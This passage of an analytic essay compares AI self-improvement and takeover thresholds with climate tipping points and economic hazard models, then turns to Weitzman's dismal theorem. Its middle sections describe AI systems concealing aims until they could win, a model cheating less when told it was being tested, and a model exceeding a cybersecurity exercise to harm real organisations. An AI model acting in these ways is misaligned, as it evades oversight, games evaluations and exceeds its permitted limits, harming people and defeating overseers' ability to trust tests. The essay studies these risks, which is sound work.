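Suppose that researchers never duplicate work and that the software's first doubling takes 12 months. With r at 1.25, the next two doublings take 10.4 and 9.1 months, and doubling times shrink so fast that infinitely many doublings would fit into less than eight years. With r at 0.8, the next two take 14.3 and 17 months, and progress keeps slowing even though AI does all the research.

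Ord points out that the equation must stop describing reality before capability becomes infinite, and adds a limit that most models omit, the time each round of improvement takes. If building and testing a new system always takes at least a month, capability remains finite after any number of months, however large each improvement is. It can still grow faster than any exponential. This limit makes the most extreme scenario less likely, but a tipping point only requires the acceleration to sustain itself for a while.

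### Estimates of the returns to research

In April 2025, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* described it as plausible that returns to software research are high enough for this kind of growth, but described the evidence as inconclusive. It also cited a survey in which the median AI researcher gave a 20 percent chance of explosive growth within two years of machines matching people at all tasks.

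Published estimates lie on both sides of 1, with the more recent ones above it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) compares a 2024 estimate of 0.83 for computer chess with 2025 estimates of 1.2 and 1.26 for computer vision and 1.89 for language models. Only the range around the language-model estimate lies entirely above 1.

Tadepalli also objects that the equation behind these numbers treats researchers as interchangeable, so that enough first-year students would equal the best scientist in the field. Tadepalli separates efficiency, the research that a unit of computing power does on tasks AI can already perform, from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can perform at all. Both must improve fast enough. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people delay everything else. If only capability improves, a fixed stock of chips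 has to cover more tasks, and the number of automated researchers does not grow.

Each requirement has its own returns, and both must exceed 1. The returns to efficiency are the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research staff. The computing power needed for a fixed result falls about 2.5-fold a year, while the number of research staff at leading companies grows about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, the ratio is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07.

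Tadepalli measures capability by the length of task that AI agents can complete, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. This length has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes 46 percent of its growth to software. Each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. Tadepalli calculates the returns to capability as 3.45.

Both numbers meet their conditions, but efficiency only barely does. When Tadepalli drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of the draws. The ranges only span the published evidence, so this figure is not the probability that an intelligence explosion will happen. Almost half of the uncertainty comes from one input, the rate of efficiency progress. None of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency progress produced an explosion, compared with 85 percent of those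 in the fastest fifth.

The model also assumes that human and AI thinking are the only scarce inputs. But AI research needs chips to train systems and run experiments, and a chip shortage could stop the acceleration even if both conditions hold.

### Evidence from automated research

Better judgement about which experiments to run would ease that shortage. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured this skill on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model under test proposed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate coding agent, the same in every run, carried out the experiments. Each attempt had 40 hours on a single high-end chip. The study compared the model's attempts with the best attempt on each problem among 24 recruited experts, who worked under the same limits.

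Claude Opus 5.5, a model from the AI company Anthropic, needed 2.3 times less computing power than the experts to reach the same score, with a 95 percent interval from 1.15 to 4.37. Since December 2025, models' efficiency by this measure has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before that. The quality of the final results has doubled every 14.6 months since 2023, with no similar acceleration.

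Jaffe and Sherburn examined 540 final submissions by models and found none with a component that was new to the literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the result reflects the problems as much as the models. A bigger limitation is that every problem came with a quick and reliable score, which frontier research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring method from two models on four of the problems, the models' efficiency fell by about half, though the sample was too small for the drop to be statistically significant. The benchmark also does not test how well models choose which problems to work on.

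Jaffe and Sherburn put their result into a 2026 model of self-improving AI by the economist Tom Cunningham and colleagues. That model's estimate of the feedback was about 0.09 per point on an index of AI capability, well below the 0.154 needed for progress to sustain itself, but it left out improvements in experimental judgement. With these included, progress sustains itself over most of the plausible range, provided that AI directs every experiment and no research money goes to people. If a third of the money still goes to human researchers, progress sustains itself in at most the upper half of the range.

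The feedback has a threshold because of this dependence on the human share. In a model simpler than Tadepalli's, human and AI researchers are interchangeable, the human staff is constant, and AI supplies a share s of the total research effort. A 1 percent improvement in software then raises that effort by only s times 1 percent, so growth accelerates only when r × s is above 1. If r is 1.25, acceleration begins when AI supplies 80 percent of the effort, and if r is 1.07, it begins at about 93 percent. If r is 0.83, it never begins.

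If r is above 1, this crossing point is a tipping point in the strict sense. Before that point, AI speeds up research but each gain fades, and after it growth accelerates even without more staff or chips. If r is below 1, the feedback resembles the melting of Arctic summer sea ice, which warming seas amplify but cannot sustain by themselves. The value of r is close to 1, but nobody has measured it well, so on this point AI differs from the climate only in degree.

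Unlike an ice sheet or the AMOC, however, the research feedback runs on chips and electricity that people supply. As long as people keep control of the machines, the tipping point is reversible, because they can switch the research systems off. The software would keep the improvements already made, but the acceleration would end.

### The capability at which people could no longer stop a system

The takeover threshold is the capability at which human control would fail if a system contested it. A system could reach this threshold and might never attempt a takeover. In the simple model of the AMOC, by contrast, crossing the threshold is enough, because the strong current disappears once enough fresh water enters the North Atlantic. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a system also needs a propensity to act against human control and enough access to do harm. Once a system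 passes the threshold, people depend on its goals to keep control, and this could continue for years without any visible change.

The capability threshold also depends on how well people can detect, contain and switch off a system, so it can rise as these defences improve. A capability that would overwhelm a company with poor security might be harmless at one that limits what its systems can access. If defences take time to build, a capability that would be safe if developers reached it slowly could be dangerous if they reached it quickly. The AMOC showed the same dependence on speed in the experiment by van Westen and colleagues.

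Self-reinforcing change starts only once an AI system acts. Each computer, account or sum of money it takes over makes it harder to dislodge and helps it take more. Past some point, people could not reverse the process even if they stopped all AI research. The tipping point is therefore in the division of control between people and machines, and capability alone does not determine when it comes.

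Economists would treat the takeover threshold as a level beyond which a catastrophe can happen at any time but may not, and they would describe that danger with a hazard rate. The threshold is therefore not a tipping point in the climate sense, although crossing it could lead to a change far harder to undo than an acceleration of research.

### Hazard models carried over to AI

Gan took the hazard models that environmental economists built for accumulated pollution and applied them to a permanent loss of control over AI. The hazard rate at time t is

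λ(t) = [h(F) + k(F) × dF/dt] × e^(−S)

F is the capability of the strongest system, h(F) is the state hazard of having that system in use, and k(F) is the step hazard of advancing to a stronger one. S is a stock of safety knowledge, such as ways to test systems or correct their goals, and it reduces both hazards in the same proportion. Adding 0.69 to S halves both hazards for every later system.

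Slower development alone doesn't change the total step hazard, but it adds state hazard because people spend longer with each dangerous system. Delay helps only if people use it to build up S.

Nobody has data from which to estimate these functions, so Gan used the judgements of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, about the period between the first AI that fully automates software engineering and the first that beats top human experts at virtually everything. The group expects this period to last 18 months if companies go at full speed, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. It puts the chance at about 40 percent if outside assessors cap each company's risk. Gan treated the capped case as a 12-month pause at the start. For the pause to lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to about 40 percent, Gan calculated, each month of research would have to produce enough safety knowledge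 to remove 8.3 percent of all later danger.

At full speed, the hazard rate in this scenario rises from 0.0047 a month to 1.2, and three quarters of the danger falls in the last three months. The research feedback is the main reason. Gan assumes that the strongest system does research ten times as fast as the earliest one with the same computing power, so capability rises through the upper half of its range in those three months.

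Gan then asks whether a regulator could promise both to limit the combined monthly hazard from three leading companies to 4.9 percent and to cause no more than a year's delay. Without safety knowledge, the final system would exceed the limit by a factor of about 57, so its hazard would have to be halved 5.8 times. Even if companies put all their computing power into safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, for a total of about 17 months, and the schedule allows 30. But if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as in the scenario, no rule can achieve both.

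One policy comes close to that minimum. Companies put all their computing power into safety research for a year, then follow the development path they would have taken at full speed. Because computing power quadruples over the year, that path then takes only an eighth of it instead of half, and safety research gets the rest. The policy fulfills both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as in the scenario. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. The full-speed figure assumes more productive research, so the gap would be wider at equal productivity. Customers would get no AI services for 30 months and lose 13 percent of the value of those services over five years.

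These percentages rest on the AI Futures Project's judgements, which Gan does not test. Gan notes that other forecasters put the risk at 25 percent and that surveyed AI researchers put it at 5 to 10 percent. A lower starting risk would change what the policy achieves but not the required productivity, because Gan sets the hazard limit in proportion to the risk.

It matters more whether knowledge gained from early systems still protects people from later ones. If half of that knowledge becomes useless, the policy fails even at the full productivity assumed in the scenario. Progress in safety is also hard to judge. Anthropic built a benchmark of 92 pairs of safety research proposals and estimated that human researchers agree with its answers 77 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

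The environmental model can be applied to AI by changing its numbers and adding one stock. It can even include a takeover threshold at an unknown level, because people who don't know where the threshold lies face some risk with each advance, and step hazard represents that risk. But nobody knows the productivity of safety research, which the model requires. How much a pause would be worth is a further question for the economics of waiting. Gan's regulator also sets the rules in advance and learns nothing about the danger from the absence of a catastrophe so far.

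### What a quiet year would show

In Lemoine and Traeger's climate model, each time the planet warms without tipping, the planner learns that the threshold must be at a higher temperature. People naturally reason the same way about AI. When developers release a stronger system and nothing terrible follows, people conclude that this level of capability is safe.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that the threshold has been crossed, meaning that some existing system could already defeat attempts to stop it and is disposed to do so. Suppose also that, if it has been crossed, there is a 30 percent chance each year that people would see clear signs of it, and that a harmless system never gives such signs. The chance that the threshold has been crossed and a year passes without signs is 0.20 × 0.70, or 14 percent. The chance that it has not been crossed,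 in which case no signs appear, is 80 percent. After one year without signs, the probability that the threshold has been crossed is therefore 14/94, or about 15 percent. After five such years, it is about 4 percent.

Delayed climate effects work the same way. If an ice sheet is already certain to collapse but has only a tiny chance of showing it in any given year, a year without signs is almost no evidence that the ice sheet is stable. If the yearly chance of a sign were 5 percent instead of 30, a year without one would lower the 20 percent probability in the example only to 19 percent. Slow signals therefore make learning harder, but the reasoning is the same.

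A glacier retreats at the same speed whether or not anyone measures it, but an AI system that hides its aims may behave differently when watched. If it has goals that its developers would correct, it has a reason to behave well while they can still correct it and to act only once it would win. The chance of a warning then depends on whether the system detects that people are watching and on what it expects them to do.

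If concealment is perfect, the probability that the system is hiding something stays at 20 percent however many quiet years pass. A clean record can even raise it. Suppose harmless systems do something alarming by accident in one year out of ten, while a system with something to hide never does. A quiet year then raises the probability from 20 to almost 22 percent.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models before their release. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), it warns that several properties that let people monitor these systems are already weakening.

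Models can also notice that they are being tested. This matters for learning only if it changes their behaviour, and there are signs that it does. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a test of Anthropic's Fable 5.2 on a task that tempts models to cheat. The model took the forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of runs, but in only 7 percent when the instructions opened with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line made almost no difference to the previous version, Fable 5.1, which cheated in 57 percent of runs without it and 53 percent with it. peralice calls the work tentative, as it took a few days and covered one task. It doesn't show that the model was pursuing a hidden goal, and the model may have read the line as a hint to follow the rules. Either way, an observer who announced the test would have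 seen about a fifth as much cheating as one who didn't.

Anthropic's own checks are consistent with this. An investigator with tools for reading a model's internal states reviews each test transcript, and a judge scores whether awareness of being tested shaped a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did in 43 percent of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

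The direction is less obvious than the argument about concealment suggests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test in which Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people.

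Here, belief in the simulation was associated with worse behaviour, so warning signs did appear. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to count such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, even if the model reasons that the situation isn't real. But test awareness reduced bad behaviour in one case and perhaps increased it in another, so no single correction would turn test results into a forecast.

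The climate model's account of learning from safe passage therefore fails fundamentally for AI systems that conceal their aims, but only for those systems. That account depends on a chance of detection that is independent of the observer, and no such number exists for a system that conceals its aims. If a system causes harm through carelessness or confusion, a long safe record is evidence of safety, much as it is for a bridge. Developers can also look for signals that a system does not control, for example by reading its internal states, as Anthropic's investigator does, or by making tests indistinguishable from ordinary use. It is unknown how well these methods work against deliberate concealment.

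Fast progress would make matters worse even if every system were transparent. Ord warns that larger jumps between successive systems would leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate strength. A developer making such jumps would have fewer steps to learn from than a climate planner who allows warming a tenth of a degree at a time and can stop after any step.

### Catastrophe without a takeover

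Some researchers think looking for a takeover threshold overlooks the more likely danger. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over society without any AI system seizing it. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on human workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI takes over these roles, that dependence disappears. A state that draws most of its revenue from automated companies has less reason to listen to its citizens, who then have less power to stop further automation. Each step may look like an ordinary improvement, and the process doesn't require any AI system to have a hidden aim.

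This process fits the climate definition of a tipping point better than the takeover threshold does. Its feedback could sustain itself, and people might be unable to leave the end state. It need not be abrupt, so the closest climate example is the loss of an ice sheet. A hazard rate describes it poorly because the catastrophe does not happen at a particular moment. Concealment is a smaller problem, since wages, tax revenue and election results are public. The difficulty is recognising the loss of influence while people still have enough left to act.

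Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025) contrasts a decisive takeover with accumulative risk, in which harms such as manipulation, cyberattacks and economic disruption slowly weaken a society's ability to cope, until a shock it would once have survived causes a collapse. The hazard models that began with Cropper fit this account if the accumulated stock is damage to institutions rather than the capability of the best system. A halt at the current level of capability would leave the damage in place, and continued use of existing systems could add to it.

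Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of a sudden threshold more completely. In *AI as Normal Technology* they argue that AI will change the world about as fast as electricity did, because organisations take decades to adapt to a new technology and move slowest where mistakes have serious consequences. They also distinguish a system's capability from its power to affect the world, which depends on the access people give it. People can limit and audit that access, as they do with other dangerous technology. In Gan's terms, Narayanan and Kapoor attribute most of the hazard to deployment and think people have far more control over it than a curve rising with capability implies.

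Some of the evidence on automated research supports them. The efficiency of models' experiments has risen sharply, but the quality of the results has improved no faster than before, and a shortage of chips could hold back research even if software keeps improving. The AISI incident supports their view of remedies, because the testers had left internet access on and the model was running without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release systems. But the harm came from a test, before any business or government had to decide whether to rely on the model, so slow adoption gives no protection against harm of this kind.

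## Fat tails and the dismal theorem

Every model described so far needs a probability of catastrophe. For the worst outcomes of climate change, economists have to guess this probability, because nobody has observed a world that is 8 or 10°C warmer. The Harvard economist Martin Weitzman argued that this guess can matter more than anything else in the analysis, including the discount rate. The extreme form of his argument, which he named the dismal theorem, implies that a small but certain addition to future consumption is worth an unlimited amount today. Nobody, including Weitzman, takes that result literally. Critics have attacked nearly every step of the argument, but a weaker version withstands their objections and is still a problem for cost-benefit analysis.

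### Thin and fat tails

The tail of a probability distribution is the part that covers extreme outcomes. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, calls a tail fat if its probabilities approach zero more slowly than exponentially, and thin otherwise. The normal distribution, or bell curve, has thin tails, and so does any distribution with a fixed maximum. The standard example of a fat tail is the Pareto distribution, or power law, in which the probability of exceeding x is proportional to 1/xᵃ for some constant a. Doubling x then divides the probability by the same number, however large x is.

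Climate sensitivity is the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. In *An Economist Tries to Grapple with Catastrophic Climate Change*, Weitzman (2011) compared two probability distributions for it. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15 percent chance of more than 4.5°C, in line with the 2007 assessment by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science.

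| Climate sensitivity above | Fat-tailed (Pareto) | Thin-tailed (normal) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

At 10°C, the Pareto probability is about 20,000 times the normal probability. Between 5 and 10°C, the Pareto probability falls by a factor of about eight, and the normal probability by a factor of more than 100,000. Evidence about the likely range does little to show which curve is right, because both curves give similar probabilities there.

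Weitzman treated 10°C of warming as the death of the planet and valued it as 200 years of income, roughly the value of a single life implied by people's behaviour. If greenhouse gases reach the equivalent of 700 parts per million of carbon dioxide, two and a half times the preindustrial level, the chance of passing 10°C is 3.2 percent with the fat tail, and eliminating that risk is worth 6.4 years of income. With the thin tail, the chance is about 0.1 percent and the value is about two months of income. At 900 parts per million, the value is 13 years with the fat tail and 4.2 years with the thin tail. The shape of the tail matters less at this level because the middle of both distributions is closer to 10°C.

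### Why high estimates of warming are hard to exclude

Without feedbacks, doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C. But feedbacks, such as the loss of reflective snow and ice, add to that. If each degree of warming leads to a further g degrees through all such feedbacks together, the total is 1.2 × (1 + g + g² + …). As long as g is below 1, this adds up to

S = 1.2 / (1 − g)

where S is climate sensitivity. In 2007 the climate scientists Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker used this formula to explain why estimates of S have a long upper tail. As Millner (2013), in *On Welfare Frameworks and Catastrophic Climate Risks*, sets out the argument, g is the sum of many separate feedbacks, so the uncertainty about it is roughly normal. But equal errors in g have unequal effects on S. If g is 0.6, S is 3°C. Lowering g by 0.2 takes one degree off, and raising it by 0.2 adds three degrees.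 At 0.9, S is 12°C.

Suppose the best estimate of g is 0.6, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A sensitivity S of 12°C corresponds to a g of 0.9, three standard deviations above the estimate, so the chance of a sensitivity at least that high is more than one in a thousand. In the far tail, doubling S halves the chance of exceeding it. This tail is even fatter than the one in Weitzman's Pareto example. It exists only because a normal distribution gives g some chance of being very close to 1, so evidence that ruled out such values would cut off the tail.

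Weitzman based his best-known numbers on 22 studies that the IPCC cited in 2007. On average, these gave S a 5 percent chance of exceeding 7°C and, more roughly, a 1 percent chance of exceeding 10°C. The studies left out the carbon that warming releases from thawing soils and other natural stores, which by one estimate adds 0.067 to g. This addition raises an S of 3°C only to 3.6°C, but in the tail it raises 7°C to 11.5°C and 10°C to 22.6°C. Weitzman rounded the result to a 5 percent chance of more than 10°C and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, and called these figures "unbelievably crude ballpark estimates".

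In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), Nordhaus objects to Weitzman's averaging of the upper limits from 22 studies. In Nordhaus's example, one study has ten observations and another has ten thousand. Combining their data gives an answer close to that of the larger, far more precise study, but averaging their upper limits gives a limit about 18 times too wide. Weitzman had already answered an earlier version of this criticism in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009), arguing that most of the studies used different models and methods, so they are not repeated samples from one correct model. Even if the objection reduced the chance of such high values from 5 percent to 2 percent, Weitzman would still find it disturbing.

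Later evidence has narrowed the range. The philosopher Corey Dethier notes in *Methodologies of Uncertainty* that the IPCC's 2021 assessment put the upper end of its "very likely" range at 5°C. That range covers 90 percent of the probability, so S has about a 5 percent chance of exceeding 5°C. The earlier figure for that threshold was 7°C. Adding the same 0.067 to g for released carbon raises the new threshold to 6.9°C, compared with 11.5°C in Weitzman's calculation. If g is normally distributed around 0.6, the chance of more than 10°C falls from 5 percent to about 1.4 percent, and the chance of more than 20°C falls from 1 percent to about 0.25 percent.

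The tail that made Weitzman's paper famous now looks about four times too heavy, a much smaller change than a switch to a thin tail would bring. The IPCC also has less confidence in the 5°C upper end of its range than in the lower end, which fits Weitzman's view that the upper tail is the hardest part to learn about.

### Deriving the theorem

Weitzman's model has two periods, the present and a time about two centuries away. People consume 1 today and C in the future, after climate damage. Let Y be the logarithm of C, so that Y = 0 means no change and each fall of 1 in Y divides consumption by about 2.7. An extra unit of consumption is worth C^(−η) to people who consume C, where η is relative risk aversion. The most they would give up today for one sure extra unit in the future is therefore

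β × E[C^(−η)] = β × E[e^(−ηY)]

where β is the weight on future welfare and E stands for the expected value.

If Y has a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation s, the answer is finite:

β × e^(−ημ + η²s²/2)

With η = 2, μ = 1 and β = 1, the sure unit is worth 0.22 units today if s is 0.5, exactly 1 if s is 1, 403 if s is 2, and nearly 9 million if s is 3. Even a small chance that s is large can therefore dominate the average.

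In reality, nobody knows s. Weitzman assumes that people learn about it from n observations, which may represent the findings of n scientific or economic studies. Their prior probability density for s is proportional to 1/sᵏ, and they update it by Bayes' rule. However many observations they have, they can't rule out any large value of s. Averaging over all possible values of s turns the normal distribution of Y into a Student-t distribution. This looks much like a bell curve in the middle, but it has a fat tail because its density for very low Y shrinks only as 1/|Y|ⁿ⁺ᵏ.

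The value of an extra unit grows as e^(η|Y|) as Y falls. An exponential eventually outgrows any power, so the product of probability and value rises without limit, and the expected value is infinite. This holds for any positive η and β and any finite amount of data.

With η = 2 and n + k = 30, the product is about 5 × 10⁻²² at Y = −10, which looks negligible, but about 7 × 10²⁶ at Y = −100. With more data, the product starts growing only at more negative values of Y, but it still grows without limit.

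Millner credits the two halves of the proof to earlier work by Michael Schwarz, who showed that an unknown spread produces the fat tail, and John Geweke, who showed that expected values can then become infinite. Weitzman combined their results in a form that doesn't depend on a normal distribution and applied it to climate change.

The arithmetic also shows why the infinity shouldn't be taken literally. At Y = −100, the whole world would consume far less than a trillionth of a trillionth of a cent, and everyone would have died long before consumption fell that low.

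### A value for civilisation

Weitzman's remedy is to put a floor under consumption. Economists routinely estimate how much money people require to accept a slightly higher risk of death. If someone wants $1,000 to accept an extra risk of 1 in 10,000, the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Typical estimates of this value are around 100 times a person's annual consumption. Weitzman uses a similar parameter, λ, for society as a whole, and describes it as something like the value of "statistical civilization as we know it".

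The parameter λ determines the consumption floor D, below which people die and their utility is zero. If η is 2, D = 1/(1 + λ), so a λ of 100 puts the floor at about 1 percent of today's consumption and a λ of 1,000 puts it at about 0.1 percent. This floor makes the value of a sure future unit of consumption finite. In its final form, the dismal theorem states that this value rises without limit as λ does.

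Weitzman gives one example of what this means for spending. If λ is 1,000, η is 2 and there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, people should be willing to give up about 83 percent of their consumption to avoid it. The general formula for this case is

share of consumption = pλ / (1 + pλ)

where p is the probability of the catastrophe. With the same p, the share is 33 percent if λ is 100 and 98 percent if λ is 10,000. Only the product of p and λ matters, so a tenfold error in the value of civilisation does as much harm as a tenfold error in the probability. Weitzman hoped at best to get λ right to within a factor of ten.

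Market behaviour is little help in valuing a civilisation. Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, questions whether economists may infer even the value of one life from the risks people accept. Frank also points out that it is unclear whether a civilisation is worth only the sum of the lives in it.

Modellers must also choose a damage function. Most integrated assessment models multiply output by something like 1/(1 + cT²), where T is warming and c is a constant. Weitzman prefers e^(−cT²), which fits the evidence at low temperatures just as well. If both are set to give a 3 percent loss of output at 3°C, the first gives a loss of 26 percent at 10°C and 58 percent at 20°C, while the second gives 29 and 74 percent. Nobody has data that would favour either function at those temperatures.

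Weitzman concludes that removing the infinity from the model is easy but leaves a large number whose size depends on choices nobody knows how to make. His claim is about how fragile cost-benefit analysis is, and it does not give a particular carbon price.

### Whether the conditions hold

Nordhaus argues that even this much requires special assumptions beyond a fat tail. Utility must fall without limit as consumption approaches zero, and the tail must be fat enough, for the given η, that the falling utility outweighs the shrinking probabilities.

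To test the second condition, Nordhaus looked at economic disasters in 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. Output per head fell by at least 15 percent in 11 percent of ten-year periods, and by more than half in 1.1 percent. The disasters fit a power law with an exponent of about 4.2, or about 2.4 for falls of more than 70 percent. Nordhaus calculates that with an exponent of 3, the theorem would hold only if η were at least 4, which is higher than most estimates.

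This is useful evidence about how often economies collapse, but weaker evidence about the extreme end of the tail. Each of these countries could receive food, aid or investment from a working world economy. Survivors also kept the records, so the data can't include a collapse that nobody survived.

Nordhaus also proposes cutting off the distribution of climate sensitivity at about 12°C. In Antarctic ice cores covering the past 400,000 years, a doubling of carbon dioxide corresponds to roughly 11°C of warming, after a correction for the stronger warming near the poles. This figure overstates the effect of carbon dioxide on temperature, because warming also releases carbon dioxide. The cutoff would eliminate Weitzman's 1 percent chance of more than 20°C but not the 5 percent chance of more than 10°C. Weitzman replies that limiting temperature does not limit the loss of welfare, since nobody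 knows what 12°C would do.

Critics have also questioned the prior belief about s. It is itself a power law, so the fat-tailed result seems to come from a fat-tailed assumption. Millner notes that another standard way to represent ignorance yields an exponential prior, and holds that this makes the tail thin. But an exponential prior does not make the answer finite in the normal example above. With η = 2, the value of a sure unit grows as e^(2s²), which is faster than any exponential shrinks. For the answer to be finite, people would need to be almost certain that s has a maximum.

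Millner's other doubt is harder to answer. Weitzman treats s as a general version of climate sensitivity that stretches or shrinks the whole distribution of economic growth, but there is no obvious reason why climate sensitivity should do this. Nordhaus adds that scientists learn about climate sensitivity mostly from physics, which the model's repeated sampling leaves out.

Nordhaus objects to the dismal theorem with the example of an asteroid that people could deflect for $10 trillion. If utility falls without limit as consumption approaches zero, they should pay even if the chance of a collision is 1 in 10^1,000,000, but no society would.

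The objection defeats the infinite version of the theorem, but it fails once Weitzman's floor is added. With λ at 1,000, η at 2 and world consumption at about $100 trillion a year, paying $10 trillion makes sense only if the chance of a collision is above about 1 in 9,000. If the chance is 1 in 10 billion, people should pay at most about $10 million.

### From a sure unit to a climate policy

The theorem gives the price of a small, certain transfer to the future, but governments have to choose a policy. John Horowitz and Andreas Lange showed that an infinite price for the first unit need not justify an unlimited sacrifice, an argument that Millner reports and generalises.

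Suppose future consumption will equal today's, except for a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will be zero, and that η is 2. The first unit saved is infinitely valuable, because it would be all people had in the bad case. Once they have some savings, each further unit is worth much less. The best plan is to save only about 3 percent of today's consumption, or about 0.6 percent if the chance is 1 in a million.

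Millner replies that nobody can store consumption safely against a climate catastrophe. People can only cut emissions, which makes the worst outcomes less likely without guaranteeing anything. Suppose that the probability density of warming falls as 1/Tᵇ at high temperatures, and that consumption falls as 1/Tᵈ. Expected welfare is then finite only if

b > 1 + d × (η − 1)

A policy helps if it raises b, which thins the tail. Roe and Baker's formula gives b = 2, and Nordhaus's version of DICE at the time has d = 2, so welfare is finite only if η is below 1.5. With a steeper damage curve that Weitzman proposed, where d is about 6.7, η must be below 1.15. Weitzman's Pareto distribution has a thinner tail, with b close to 4, so with d = 2 welfare is finite for any η below about 2.5. Whether welfare is finite at ordinary degrees of risk aversion therefore depends on assumptions about temperatures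 that nobody has observed.

The physics of warming provides another way to avoid the theorem's conclusion. Climate sensitivity measures warming after the planet has fully adjusted. The time this takes rises with the square of the sensitivity, so a planet with a sensitivity of 9°C takes nine times as long to adjust as one with a sensitivity of 3°C. In a simple model that Millner uses, warming by any given date has a maximum even if sensitivity has no upper limit.

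Millner does not think this saves the standard models, because their damage functions leave people with something to consume even at temperatures that would boil blood. If consumption reaches zero at some temperature, warming may eventually reach that temperature, and expected welfare is again infinitely low when η is 1 or more. But if utility has a floor, the delay matters a great deal, because at a time preference of 1 percent a year, a catastrophe 300 years away counts for a twentieth as much as one today.

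In *High Impact, Low Probability*, Dietz (2011) put fat-tailed distributions for climate sensitivity and economic costs into PAGE, another integrated assessment model. Frank reports the results for a version that caps losses at 99 percent of consumption. With no new climate policy, a time preference of 0.1 percent and an η of 1, the average social cost of carbon was $445 a tonne, and the middle 90 percent of results ran from $21 to $1,862. With a time preference of 1.5 percent and an η of 3, the average was $346.

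If governments stabilised greenhouse gases at 550 parts per million, the two averages were $378 and $224. The United States government had used the same model with its usual settings and a discount rate of 2.5 percent, and got about $43. Dietz concludes that the tail strongly affects the estimates but that time preference can still matter, contrary to Weitzman's stronger statements.

### How bad a catastrophe can be

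Millner considers the usual utility function the weakest part of the theorem. Economists chose it because it is easy to work with, and its behaviour near zero consumption does not reflect anyone's considered view of extinction. Millner tries an alternative in which even zero consumption has a finite utility, set by a parameter ν. With an extremely fat-tailed distribution and an η of 4, raising ν from 0.001 to 1 reduces the value of a guaranteed unit of future consumption by a factor of about 100 million. Raising ν above 1 makes little further difference.

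Millner adds that once utility has a lower limit, events below some threshold probability cannot change which of two policies is better, and concludes that the dismal theorem then does not matter for policy. This goes too far, because the threshold may be extremely low. In Weitzman's example with λ at 1,000, utility has a lower limit, yet a 0.5 percent risk still justifies giving up most of present consumption.

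The lower limit can even make a thin tail worse than a fat one. Millner attributes this finding to Robert Pindyck, an economist who capped how valuable an extra unit of consumption can become. In Weitzman's own figures, for example, the chance of at least 5°C of warming at 700 parts per million is 29 percent with the thin-tailed distribution and 25 percent with the fat-tailed one. If 5°C is already about as bad as things can get, the thin-tailed world is more dangerous, because severe damage is more likely there and the shape of the tail beyond 5°C doesn't matter.

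Choosing the lower limit is an ethical decision as well as an empirical one, and surveys of what individuals would pay may not settle it. Millner shows that total welfare can fall without limit even if every person's utility has a floor, because a tiny minority of extremely risk-averse people can dominate the sum. Weitzman's model also treats catastrophe as a fall in average consumption and ignores how many people are alive. Extinction is a different kind of loss from extreme poverty, and how bad it is depends on whether the lives that would otherwise have followed have value.

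### Which possibilities to count

Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagree about which possibilities an economist should count when advising a government, and that much of the debate has missed this. Both accept that nobody knows the probability of the worst climate outcomes. Nordhaus takes this as a reason to base policy on the best current estimates and revise it as evidence arrives, while Weitzman takes it as a reason to include those outcomes in the calculation, with a probability distribution wide enough to reflect the ignorance. New evidence may allow economists to estimate the probability of some outcomes, but it cannot settle how to treat those whose probability is still unknown.

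Weitzman's best argument here concerns the consequences of error. If two equally credible experts disagree about whether a house needs fire insurance, the owner should not decide by tossing a coin, because wrongly going without insurance is much worse than wrongly buying it. The same reasoning applies to the two distributions for climate sensitivity. Someone who gives each of them even odds faces a 0.7 percent chance that sensitivity exceeds 10°C. Even someone who gives the fat-tailed one only a 1 percent chance of being right faces a probability 200 times higher than the thin-tailed one implies, so a person can ignore the fat tail only if they are almost certain that it is wrong.

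Frank argues that economists who advise governments have a duty to report their uncertainty honestly and to consider the harm that would result if they were wrong. An analysis that leaves out catastrophe may fail to do either.

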